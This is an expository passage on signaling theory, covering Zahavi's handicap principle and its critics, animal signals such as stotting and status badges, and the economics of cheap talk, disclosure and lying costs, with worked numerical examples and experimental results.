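Let r = 0.5, d = 0.3 and a = 0.8. Then ra is 0.4, which is more than d, so the donor wants to help a needy relative. If b is 0.1, a healthy sender would gain 0.1 from the water but lose rd, or 0.15, through the harm to its relative. It doesn't want the water, so requests will be honest even if asking has no cost. If b is 0.4, a healthy sender wants the water, but the donor would rather keep it, since it would lose 0.3 by giving and only 0.2 by refusing. Asking must now have a cost of at least 0.25 to keep healthy senders quiet. Needy senders would accept a cost of up to 0.65.

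Maynard Smith recalled in an interview that he hadn't thought about cost-free honest signals until they "fell out of the model". They occur in the model when the sender wants the donor's water in exactly the cases in which the donor wants to give it.

Honest, costly signaling can also leave both sides worse off than no signaling. Suppose that b is 0.4, t is 0.25 and 60% of senders are needy, and count a relative's losses at one half. If senders never signaled, the donor would always give water, because it would lose 0.3 by giving and an average of 0.32 by refusing. The sender would then lose 0.15 and the donor 0.3. With honest signaling, the sender loses 0.4 and the donor loses 0.335 on average. Neither can do better by changing its behavior alone, so natural selection can still maintain the signal.

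### Honest signals that cost little or nothing

Requests can be honest without being costly, even when interests conflict. Peter Hurd showed this for simple games in 1995, and Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom developed the argument in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* (2001). In the Sidney game with b at 0.4, only a healthy sender has to be deterred from asking. If asking would cost a healthy sender 0.25 and a needy one nothing, both behave as before. Healthy senders don't ask, so no sender incurs the cost.

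Graded signals can work in the same way. Suppose a male gains one unit of fitness for each unit that females' opinion of him rises. He can advertise up to his true quality without losing fitness, but each unit beyond that loses him two. A male of quality 5 then advertises at 5 and loses nothing. At 6 he would gain one unit and lose two, and at 4 he would lose one and save nothing. This is consistent with Grafen's converse in the respect that matters, since going further would lose him more than he gained. Grafen's smooth functions rule out the sharp bend in this example, but Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that a smooth cost curve can make the cost of honest signaling arbitrarily small.

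Senders can also separate because they gain different amounts, as Nelson's advertisers do. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of nestlings whose begging attracts predators. The danger may be the same for every chick, but only a hungry one gains enough from a meal to make calling worthwhile. Grafen's model allows for different benefits as well as different costs, because its formal condition concerns the ratio between the two, although biologists often describe it as requiring different costs.

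Thomas Getty argued in the 1990s and 2000s that biologists should think of signaling as an investment that better animals make more efficiently. In Grafen's example, if a male of quality 0.5 raises his advertising level from 3 to 4, his chance of survival falls from 12.5% to about 6%. For a male of quality 0.8, it falls from 51% to 41%. The better male loses more percentage points, but only a fifth of his chance of surviving, while the other male loses half. If the extra advertising would bring either of them 40% more mates, the better male's expected matings would rise by 12% and the other's would fall by 30%. The better male advertises more because he gets a better return.

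Számadó, Zachar and colleagues generalized the point in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023). They showed how to construct the costs that make signals honest in games between one sender and one receiver, and found that an honest sender's cost could take any value, even a negative one, meaning that the signal benefits the sender however the receiver responds. The signal stays honest because senders face different trade-offs, and a sender in poor condition would lose more than it gained by sending the signal of one in good condition. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's pause could in principle be credible even if it cost the developer nothing, provided that pausing would have left a developer that knew of no danger worse off.

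An experiment with people supports this analysis. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had participants play signaling games in which an honest signal was costly, free or profitable. Participants signaled honestly in every treatment where the trade-off depended on the sender's condition, regardless of the honest signal's cost. The experiment shows that people respond to such incentives, but it does not show which incentives animals face.

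### The dispute over waste

Penn and Számadó argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They consider Zahavi's reasoning circular, because he explained costly signals by their reliability and reliable signals by their cost. They also object to the word "waste". A tail that shortens a peacock's life but gives him more offspring increases his fitness, so it is not wasteful in evolutionary terms, and natural selection should not favor signaling beyond the point where it increases fitness. In their view, Grafen misinterpreted his own model, in which males advertise only as much as benefits them.

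Chisausky and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2001 paper on free signals, accept that the general principle is false, since honest signals don't have to be costly. But they defend the narrower claim that signals can be honest because they cost some senders more than others, and they keep the name "handicap hypothesis" for it. They place costly and nearly free signals at opposite ends of one scale, where a signal's position depends on how steeply the cost rises for a sender that exaggerates.

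The critics have not accepted this compromise. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) complain that some biologists changed the definition of the handicap principle to fit Grafen's model but kept Zahavi's label. They propose replacing the principle with a theory of trade-offs that covers both honest and dishonest signals. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) attributes some of the confusion to Zahavi, who used the word "handicap" for several ideas, some of them incompatible with natural selection.

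The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Neither believes that waste alone makes a signal honest, and both accept that the cost a cheat would incur can be enough to keep signals honest. The narrower definition therefore has a sound theoretical basis, whatever biologists call it. Biologists can't work out from the theory what costs honest animals incur, because cost curves of different shapes can all support honesty. A theory of trade-offs has the same limitation, and it will also be hard to test unless biologists specify in advance which trade-off a signal depends on.

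Számadó and colleagues claim that the field evidence already contradicts Zahavi, and they cite Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment on long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya. The male's tail is about half a meter long. Andersson divided 36 males into four groups of nine. He cut the tails of one group to about 14 centimeters and glued the pieces onto the tails of another, lengthening them by about 25 centimeters. As controls, he cut and reglued the tails of the third group and left the fourth group's tails alone. He then counted new nests in the males' territories and found that the males with lengthened tails attracted the most females.

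Andersson assigned the tail lengths, so the longer-tailed males can't have attracted more females just because better males grow longer tails. The experiment is good evidence that females respond to the tail itself. But Zahavi also expected long tails to attract mates, so this result doesn't refute his theory. A test of the theory would also have to measure how much the extra length harms survival, and whether it harms weak males more.

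Graham Askew looked for a cost of the peacock's train by measuring take-off flights before and after removing the long feathers. He reported in 2014 that the train made no significant difference. This counts against one of the burdens Zahavi proposed, that the train makes it harder to escape predators, but the train could still be costly to grow or make the bird easier to find.

### Signals that are hard to fake

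Some signals are honest because they are physically tied to what the receiver wants to know. Biologists call such a signal an *index*. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of a spider that shakes its web to show a rival how heavy it is. A heavier spider shakes the web harder, and a lighter one can't match it however hard it tries. Both spiders do best by shaking as hard as they can, so the shaking shows which is heavier.

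Few signals are impossible to fake. The pitch of a red deer's roar reflects the length of his neck, which reflects his body size and therefore his fighting ability. Stags could in principle evolve longer necks without becoming better fighters, but the longer necks would probably harm them more than the deeper roars helped. If so, the roar is honest for the same reason as any other signal that would do a cheater more harm than good, and the physical connection between pitch and neck length explains why cheating would be harmful.

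The same ambiguity affects *stotting*, the high, stiff-legged bouncing of gazelles that have noticed a predator. Grafen used it as a hypothetical example of a handicap. Jumping slows a gazelle down, and the delay is more dangerous to a slow runner, so a predator might infer that a gazelle that jumps high isn't worth chasing. He stressed that zoologists would have to test this explanation in the field.

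Clare FitzGibbon and John Fanshawe had already looked for such evidence in the Serengeti, in *Stotting in Thomson's Gazelles* (1988). They observed hunts by African wild dogs, which chase their prey over long distances, and recorded how the gazelles in each group stotted. The dogs concentrated on gazelles that stotted at lower rates. Gazelles that escaped were more likely to have stotted than those the dogs killed, and had stotted for longer. In the dry season, when food is scarce, gazelles stotted less often and at lower rates. They also stotted less at cheetahs, which rely on surprise and a short sprint, so a gazelle's stamina matters less in escaping them.

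These observations fit a signal of condition better than, for example, an alarm to the rest of the herd. But FitzGibbon and Fanshawe didn't manipulate the stotting, so the dogs may have chosen their prey by some other visible sign of weakness, such as an uneven gait. The results also can't show whether a weak gazelle is unable to stot quickly, which would make stotting an index, or is able to but would lose too much ground.

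### Signals policed by other animals

A signal that costs nothing to produce can still be honest if other animals test it. Grafen describes a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals competing for something first announce, at no cost, whether they are strong or weak. A weak animal gives way to a strong one, and animals of equal strength fight. A weak animal that claims to be strong will scare off weak rivals, but a strong rival will attack it.

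Whether a weak animal gains by bluffing depends on how common strong rivals are. Suppose that the prize is worth 4, that a weak animal attacked by a strong one loses 10, and that two weak animals that fight gain an average of 1.5 each. A bluffer gains 4 instead of 1.5 against a weak rival, but loses 10 against a strong one, when it could have retreated and lost nothing. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than one rival in five is strong. In this model, a false claim harms the bluffer only through its consequences.

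Biologists have applied this idea to *status badges*, patches of color that indicate an animal's fighting ability but seem to take few resources to produce. In a 2004 experiment, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale painted the faces of female paper wasps, altering the markings of some, and then paired them with wasps they had never met. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered markings than toward losers whose markings the paint had left unchanged. This is direct evidence of a penalty for a false badge, although it comes from staged contests rather than wild nests.

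Harris's sparrows live in flocks in winter, and dominant birds have more black on the head and throat. In a 1978 paper, Sievert Rohwer and Frank Rohwer described experiments in which they dyed subordinate birds black, gave them testosterone to make them more aggressive, or did both. Birds that were only dyed looked dominant but didn't act dominant, and other birds attacked them. Birds given only testosterone acted aggressively but didn't rise in rank, because their rivals didn't back down. Birds that received both treatments did rise in rank. Dark feathers therefore influence rivals only if the bird's behavior matches them, so a weak bird has little to gain from growing dark feathers alone.

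The evidence for the best-known example is weaker. *How online misinformation works* (2025) cites the badges of house sparrows and Harris's sparrows as signals that are honest because of what happens to cheats. In house sparrows the badge is the male's black bib, and early studies found that males with larger bibs were dominant. In 2018, Alfredo Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined published and unpublished data and found that the relationship was small and uncertain. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish favorable results.

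Policing doesn't have to eliminate cheats. Grafen argues that a signal must be honest on average, because otherwise receivers would evolve to ignore it, and he compares cheating to a tax on the signal's meaning. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, deny that signals must be honest even on average. They are right if "on average" means that most signals are true. Suppose a bird can't tell wasps from harmless flies with the same stripes. If being stung is much worse than missing a meal, the bird should avoid both, even when most striped insects are harmless. The regulator who recalled 150 heaters, 90 of them safe, was in the same position. But the stripes must still have a likelihood ratio above one, meaning that an insect that stings is more likely to have them than a harmless one.

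## What costless messages can convey

In Enquist's model of animal contests, announcing one's strength is free, and a bluff harms the bluffer only through a rival's response. Much human communication works the same way. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) suspect in *Cheap Talk* that people share more information through ordinary talk than through costly signals or prices. They argue that speakers can have a reason to tell the truth even when talk is free. The words don't directly affect anyone's payoff, but the listener acts on them, and the speaker usually cares what the listener does.

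### Shared and opposed interests

In their main example, Sally applies to a company, Rayco, which can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers the two equally likely.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Low | Sally 0, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

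This is a coordination game, because both sides want Sally in the job that suits her. She can tell Rayco her ability, and Rayco can believe her, since a lie would put her in the wrong job and hurt them both. She therefore doesn't need a costly degree to prove her ability.

Now suppose the demanding job is better paid, so that Sally would get 2 from it even if her ability is low. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco's estimate that she has it stays at 50%. Rayco would offer her the demanding job only if it were more than 75% confident that her ability is high, because it gains 3 from placing a low-ability worker in the right job and only 1 from placing a high-ability worker in the right job. Sally therefore gets the undemanding job even if her ability is high, in which case she would welcome a costly way to prove it.

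Talk also conveys nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a soccer player taking a penalty tells the goalkeeper he will shoot left. If the goalkeeper took this as evidence that the shot would go left, the player would say "left" and shoot right. If the goalkeeper took it as evidence that the shot would go right, the player would say "left" and shoot left. In equilibrium, the goalkeeper can't learn anything useful from the remark.

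### Why listeners can always ignore talk

As with the manufacturers' warnings, there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores Sally and she may as well choose her words at random. The tests that theorists use to choose among equilibria in Spence's model don't eliminate it. The intuitive criterion depends on who could gain from an unexpected message, but if Sally babbles by using every available phrase at random, no message is unexpected. Blume, Lai and Lim (2020) explain in their survey of the experiments, also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, that the other standard tests fail for similar reasons.

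Farrell and Rabin nevertheless consider babbling absurd in Sally's first situation. Rayco would have to treat "my ability is high" as noise, although it understands English and she has no reason to lie. In their view, people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell had turned this idea into a formal test in 1993. Suppose a speaker departs from an equilibrium by saying "my type is in this group", and all the types in the group, but no others, would gain from being believed. The listener should then believe the statement, and the equilibrium fails the test. The babbling equilibrium fails because an able Sally can say that her ability is high and should be believed.

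Farrell's test doesn't always favor more communication. Suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for one of them or as a manager who will choose between them. Sally gets 3 as a manager but only 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task. Rayco gets 5 from hiring her for the right task, 3 from making her a manager and −2 from hiring her for the wrong task. In one equilibrium she reveals the right task and gets 2, but this requires Rayco to interpret anything she says as naming one of the tasks. She would do better to say "I won't tell you until you make me a manager", and Rayco has no reason to misunderstand her. The test correctly rejects this equilibrium. In some other games it rejects every equilibrium, so it can't serve as a general rule.

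An experiment that Andreas Blume and three colleagues published in 1998 suggests that people with common interests don't remain in a babbling equilibrium for long. In each group, each of six senders learned which of two situations they were in and sent the message "A" or "B" to one of six receivers. If the receiver chose the right action, both players had a 70% chance of winning a dollar. The messages had no agreed meaning, and in the first round receivers chose correctly 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. By the twentieth round, they chose correctly 95% of the time. Participants could see what the whole group had done in earlier rounds, and groups made much less progress without this record.

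### Two tests of a promise

People also use cheap talk to announce what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. It is *self-committing* if being believed would give the speaker a reason to carry it out.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and their town has three equally good restaurants. If Susan says she is going to the second one, she wants Roberto to believe her only if she is really going there. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go too. Roberto can rely on her statement because it passes both tests.

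In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. Suppose two partners, Susan and Roberto, each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan's promise to work hard isn't self-signaling, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she intends to do. It isn't self-committing either, because she gets more by slacking whether or not he believes her.

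Some statements pass only one test. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. If Artemis promises to hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Artemis will want to keep the promise, since 9 is more than 8. But she would make the same promise if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would get 8 instead of 7 if Calliope hunted stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that his argument has merit but suspect that talking would still help the hunters. Either way, Calliope does better by hunting stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure that Artemis will do the same.

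### How much a biased expert will tell

An expert's interests often partly overlap with the listener's. Suppose a safety engineer knows how dangerous a heater is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who considers every value equally likely, has to decide how strict a rule to impose, on the same scale. If the danger is t and the rule is a, the regulator loses (a − t)² and the engineer loses (a − t − b)². So the regulator wants a rule of t, while the engineer wants t + b. The gap b is the engineer's *bias*, and the regulator knows its size. This is the standard case of the model Crawford and Sobel published in 1982.

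The engineer can't credibly report an exact number. If the regulator took his figures at face value, the engineer would add b. If the regulator then subtracted b, the engineer would add 2b, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect tells the receiver only which of several intervals contains t. Vague messages can be credible because claiming the next interval up may exaggerate the danger by more than the engineer wants.

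The length of the intervals follows from this. A regulator who knows only that t is in a certain interval does best to choose its midpoint. Let two neighboring intervals run from x to y and from y to z. If the danger is exactly y, the engineer must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise engineers with a danger slightly above or below y would switch. The rule he wants, y + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

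y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

(z − y) − (y − x) = 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or NL + 2N(N − 1)b. This must equal 1, and L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the others have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533. The boundaries are at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the regulator responds to the three messages with rules of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. Two intervals require a bias below 0.25, so at 0.25 or more the engineer can't convey anything.

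| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Lowest interval | Highest interval | Regulator's average loss (no information = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.74 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.47 to 1 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 1 | 37 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 1 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 100 |

An engineer biased toward alarm is least precise about high danger. When b is 0.05, his most reassuring message narrows the danger to about an eighth of the scale, while his most alarming one covers more than half of it. Reassurance goes against his interest, so the regulator can take it almost literally. An equal bias toward complacency would reverse the pattern, with boundaries at 0.533 and 0.867, and the engineer's most alarming message would be the most precise. A listener would likewise need to know the direction of an AI developer's bias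 to interpret its public warnings.

The model determines how much the messages convey but not their wording. Every engineer who knows that the danger is above 0.467 could say "the danger is 1". Almost all of them would be lying, as Blume and colleagues point out in a similar example, but the regulator would understand that the danger is above 0.467 and set a rule of 0.733. The regulator would still prefer some of these engineers to send the middle message, which leads to a rule of 0.3. If the danger is 0.48, for example, 0.3 is closer to it than 0.733 is.

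The engineer also loses because the regulator wouldn't believe an exact report. His average loss is b² more than the regulator's, so with a bias of 0.05 it is about 0.018 in the three-interval equilibrium. If he could bind himself to report exactly, it would be only 0.0025. Equilibria with two intervals, or with no information conveyed, also exist at this bias, but both sides do worse in them on average. Crawford and Sobel therefore expected people to settle on the most informative equilibrium. Their argument is about what the parties would choose before the engineer learns the danger, and it doesn't guarantee that they will reach that equilibrium.

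### Reputation

The engineer in this model speaks once. If he expected to give advice again, he would have a reason to be accurate now. Sobel studied this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where the listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend who shares her interests or an enemy whose interests oppose hers. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to gain her trust and then deceive her when the stakes are high.

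Suppose 70% of a listener's advisers are friends who always tell the truth, and the rest are enemies. If enemies lied half the time, one piece of accurate advice would raise the probability that the adviser is a friend to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82%. But if an enemy can gain five times as much by deceiving her next year as this year, he may always tell the truth this year. His accurate advice is useful to her, but her estimate stays at 70% because a friend would have given the same advice. A good record on minor questions is therefore weak evidence about what an adviser will say on a major one.

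Concern for reputation can also silence honest advisers, as Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001). Suppose 20% of advisers are alarmists who always warn, while the rest share the listener's interests and know whether a product is dangerous. If an honest adviser warns and the danger turns out to be real, the listener still thinks there is a 20% chance that he is an alarmist, since an alarmist would have warned too. If he keeps quiet, she knows he isn't one. Honest advisers who care enough about being trusted later will therefore keep quiet even when the product is dangerous. Only alarmists then warn, and since they always do, the listener learns nothing about the product from their warnings.

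### Several experts and several audiences

A listener can also consult more than one expert. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan gave conditions under which two biased experts who know the truth will reveal all of it, including that their biases aren't too large. The listener acts on the reports if they agree and otherwise responds in a way that neither expert likes. In *A Model of Expertise*, also from 2001, Krishna and Morgan had the experts speak in turn and found that consulting a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases and never helps if both are biased in the same direction.

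Marco Battaglini objected in 2002 that experts can fully reveal a single quantity only if the listener holds implausible beliefs when their reports disagree. Suppose one expert wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the regulator does and the other wants one 0.1 more lenient. The strict expert reports a danger of 0.55 and the lenient one reports 0.50. The regulator can't tell whether the strict expert exaggerated or the lenient one understated. To deter both from lying, it would have to impose a rule of at most 0.35 or at least 0.70, far from both reports. Such a rule would make sense only if the regulator believed that both experts were badly wrong.

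Battaglini found a more robust solution for decisions that involve more than one quantity. Suppose a regulator sets separate rules for fire and electric shock. A maker of fire alarms wants stricter fire rules, and a maker of circuit breakers wants stricter shock rules, but neither has a stake in the other's field. The regulator can ask each maker about the danger it doesn't profit from. Battaglini showed that a listener can usually find a question for each of two experts that the expert has no stake in, however large their biases.

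In the laboratory, this works best when it is obvious what to ask. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that receivers got more information from two senders than from one. Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson found that senders revealed the truth reasonably well if each shared an interest with the receiver on one of the two quantities as the experiment presented them. If the shared interest was in a combination of the two, senders exaggerated. Getting the truth is harder still when there is only one quantity. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private biases reported on one number. Receivers did well by averaging the reports, but the senders exaggerated increasingly over the rounds.

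A speaker may also have several listeners. Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that speaking to two audiences at once can make a speaker honest with both. Suppose a company wants investors to think its technology is powerful and a regulator to think it is weak. It would mislead either one in private. If it publicly claims that its technology is powerful, the regulator's response costs it $3 million whether or not the claim is true. The company gains $5 million from investors if the claim is true and $2 million if it is false, so it makes the claim only when it is true. With other payoffs, an additional audience can make an honest speaker unreliable. Battaglini and Uliana Makarov observed both effects in the laboratory.

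### Burning money alongside talk

An expert can also combine costless messages with burned money, the kind of wasteful spending that could reveal a soft drink's quality. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, 2000) adds this option to the Crawford-Sobel model and shows that it can make more, or even all, of the expert's information credible.

Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.25, at which free talk conveys nothing, and money is measured in the same units as the losses. The regulator imposes a rule of 0.75 if the engineer publicly burns 0.25 and a rule of 0.25 if he doesn't. When the danger is 0.5, the engineer wants a rule of 0.75. He loses 0.25 either way, because he either burns that much money or gets a rule that is too lenient. He prefers to burn the money if the danger is higher and to keep it if the danger is lower. The amount burned is the same at every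 level of danger, but the engineer gains more from the stricter rule when the danger is greater.

To reveal the danger exactly, the engineer would have to burn 2bt, because a slight exaggeration gains him 2b per unit. With a bias of 0.05, he would burn 0.05 on average, and his total loss would be 0.0525, compared with about 0.018 in the three-interval equilibrium of free talk. The regulator would learn the exact danger, but the engineer would do better with vague words. In 2007, Navin Kartik corrected Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and proved that free talk can influence the listener alongside burned money only if it could do so alone. If the bias is too large for free talk to work, only burned money can convey information.

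### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely measure an expert's bias in the field, so most tests of the theory are laboratory games in which the researchers set the bias. The best known is in Cai and Wang's 2003 working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which they published in revised form in 2006. Their participants were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by d, the bias. Both players knew the payoffs, and no two people played each other more than once.

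The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those Cai and Wang observed. A correlation of 1 between number and message means the message reveals the number, and 0 means it reveals nothing.

| Bias d | Number and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Number and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
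| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less as the bias grew. But at every bias except the smallest, senders told more of the truth and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. The difference was largest at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that people learned to behave differently over 31 rounds.

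Receivers lost money by trusting the messages. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6. The messages were still informative. When senders said "5", 44% of the time the number was 1 and 29% of the time it was 5, and it averaged 3.25. Receivers could have earned more than 71.6 by discounting the messages correctly.

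Cai and Wang's main explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and names the action he wants, so at a bias of 4 he says "5" when the number is 1. A receiver who anticipates this subtracts 4, and a sender who anticipates the subtraction says "9". This explains why some senders who said "5" had seen a 1 and others had seen a 5, and it is consistent with "9" being the most common message. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of participants to one of these types. A model in which people hold correct beliefs about each other but make random errors also fits the data well, so we can't tell from the choices alone how people were reasoning.

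In 2010, Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer looked for further evidence by tracking senders' eyes. Senders looked disproportionately at the payoffs for the true number, and their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies. This fits the idea that senders start from the truth and reason from there, but the dilation could reflect either guilt or mental effort. Some people may also dislike lying, in which case their messages aren't entirely costless. Daniel Wood estimated in 2016 that limited reasoning and honesty both played a part in his experiments, and that limited reasoning mattered more.

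Blume and colleagues report excess honesty and trust throughout this literature, with one recent exception in a market where people paid for advice. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports the same pattern among Taiwanese participants. But more communication doesn't necessarily benefit the listener. In a 1999 experiment by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz, sellers could describe an asset's quality as they liked. Talk led to more sales, mainly because gullible buyers believed inflated claims and often paid more than the asset was worth.

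The size of the effect may depend on the laboratory setting. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* objects that most experiments make senders send a number. The theory predicts that senders will want to be vague, but when they have to send a number, they may find it easier to exaggerate. Participants also know exactly how biased their partners are, while the audience for a company's warning usually doesn't know how biased the company is.

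## Checkable evidence, binding promises and penalties for lying

A listener who doesn't know how biased a speaker is can ask for proof, such as a manufacturer's test records. If the speaker can withhold the evidence but not fake it, economists call showing it *verifiable disclosure*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the theory in separate papers in 1981 and found that a speaker may be unable to hide bad news even if nobody can force them to disclose it.

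### Why silence can give a sender away

Suppose heaters come in three equally common qualities. Buyers would pay $100 for a good one, $60 for a middling one and $50 for a poor one, but they can't tell them apart. Each maker has a test report that shows its heater's quality and can publish it for free.

If no maker published a report, buyers would pay the average, $70. The maker of a good heater would do better to publish and get $100. Buyers would then conclude that a heater without a report is middling or poor and pay only $55 for it, so the maker of a middling heater would publish too and get $60. Only poor heaters would be left without reports, and buyers would be right to assume the worst about them and pay $50. Theorists call this process *unraveling*.

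The argument works only if publishing is cheap. If it costs $20, the maker of a good heater still publishes and nets $80. The maker of a middling heater would net $40, less than even a poor heater sells for, and so doesn't publish. Buyers pay $55 for a heater without a report because they can't tell whether it is middling or poor. If publishing costs $50, nobody does it. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* examines cases where several interested parties choose which facts to show a decision-maker. When reporting is costly, they typically don't reveal everything, and the decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

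Buyers also have to know that the maker has a report. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. Suppose that 300 of 600 makers have never tested their heaters, and that the other 300 are split equally between good, middling and poor results. An untested maker can't prove that it has no report. If only the 100 makers with good results publish, the other 500 heaters are worth $64 on average, so makers with middling or poor results prefer to pass for untested. If 90% of makers had tested, those with middling results would publish too. Those with poor results would still pass for untested and get $55.

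### Concealing a danger

The same reasoning applies to the regulator who believes that 10% of heaters are dangerous and will order a recall if the probability of danger exceeds 25%. If every maker has conclusive test results, the makers of safe heaters publish theirs and the regulator recalls all the other heaters, so the maker of a dangerous heater gains nothing by keeping quiet.

Now suppose that only half of 1,000 makers have tested, and that safe makers publish whenever they can because customers like to see the results. The 450 makers with proof of safety publish it, and the other 550 stay silent. Of those 550, 100 have dangerous heaters. That is about 18%, too low for a recall, so a maker that knows its heater is dangerous can keep selling it. Silence leads to a recall only if more than two thirds of makers have tested. Below that point, an untested maker may prefer not to find out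 whether its heater is safe, but above it, the maker has a strong reason to test, since nine in ten untested makers would be able to prove that their heaters are safe.

Unraveling may not start if evidence can exist for only one of the two possibilities. A fire in the laboratory proves that a heater can catch fire, but no number of uneventful tests proves that it can't. Safe makers then have nothing to publish, so dangerous makers can stay silent without standing out. Suppose half of the 100 dangerous makers have recorded such a fire, and 60% of those want a recall because they expect large damages claims. Those 30 publish, and 7.2% of the 970 silent makers still make dangerous heaters. The regulator learns about the dangers that makers want it to know about, and has to find the others through inspections or a legal duty to hand over records. An AI developer that wants its warning believed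 could likewise publish its evidence when it pauses.

### When senders can lie at a price

Most statements can be faked, but doing so takes effort or carries risk. A taxpayer can understate her income but risks an audit, and a manager who inflates his company's profits has to spend time doctoring the accounts. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such disincentives to the Crawford-Sobel model. In the simplest version, the sender loses nothing by telling the truth, and each further step away from it lowers the sender's payoff by more than the last.

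Take the safety engineer with a bias of 0.25, at which free talk conveys nothing. Suppose that claiming a danger of x when the true danger is t now costs him k(x − t)², in the same units as his other losses. As before, he gains 2b per unit if the regulator slightly overestimates the danger. Raising his claim costs him 2k(x − t) for each unit he adds. In equilibrium the two effects must balance, so the claim rises with the true danger at the rate

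x′(t) = b / [k(x − t)]

An engineer who knows of no danger has no one below him to distinguish himself from, so he tells the truth. Starting from there, the solution is

t = x − (b/k)(1 − e<sup>−kx/b</sup>)

With k equal to 1, this gives the following claims:

| True danger | Engineer's claim | Regulator's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Above 0.66 | 1 | 0.83 |

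The engineer exaggerates, and the regulator works out the true danger from his claim. If the engineer honestly reported a danger of 0.28, the regulator would assume the usual exaggeration and infer a danger of about 0.11. He therefore exaggerates and incurs the penalty for lying even though he deceives nobody, much as productive workers in Spence's model pay for education that teaches them nothing.

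Claims can't exceed 1, so all engineers who know of a danger above 0.66 claim 1, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that some of this bunching remains however large the penalty for lying is, although it shrinks as the penalty grows. The regulator's average loss in the example is still only 4% of what it would be with no information. A penalty can therefore make statements useful without stopping people from lying, and a regulator who dismissed every inflated warning as a lie would lose information. But the penalty has to be large enough relative to the bias. At a bias of 0.5, statements convey nothing unless k is above 0.25.

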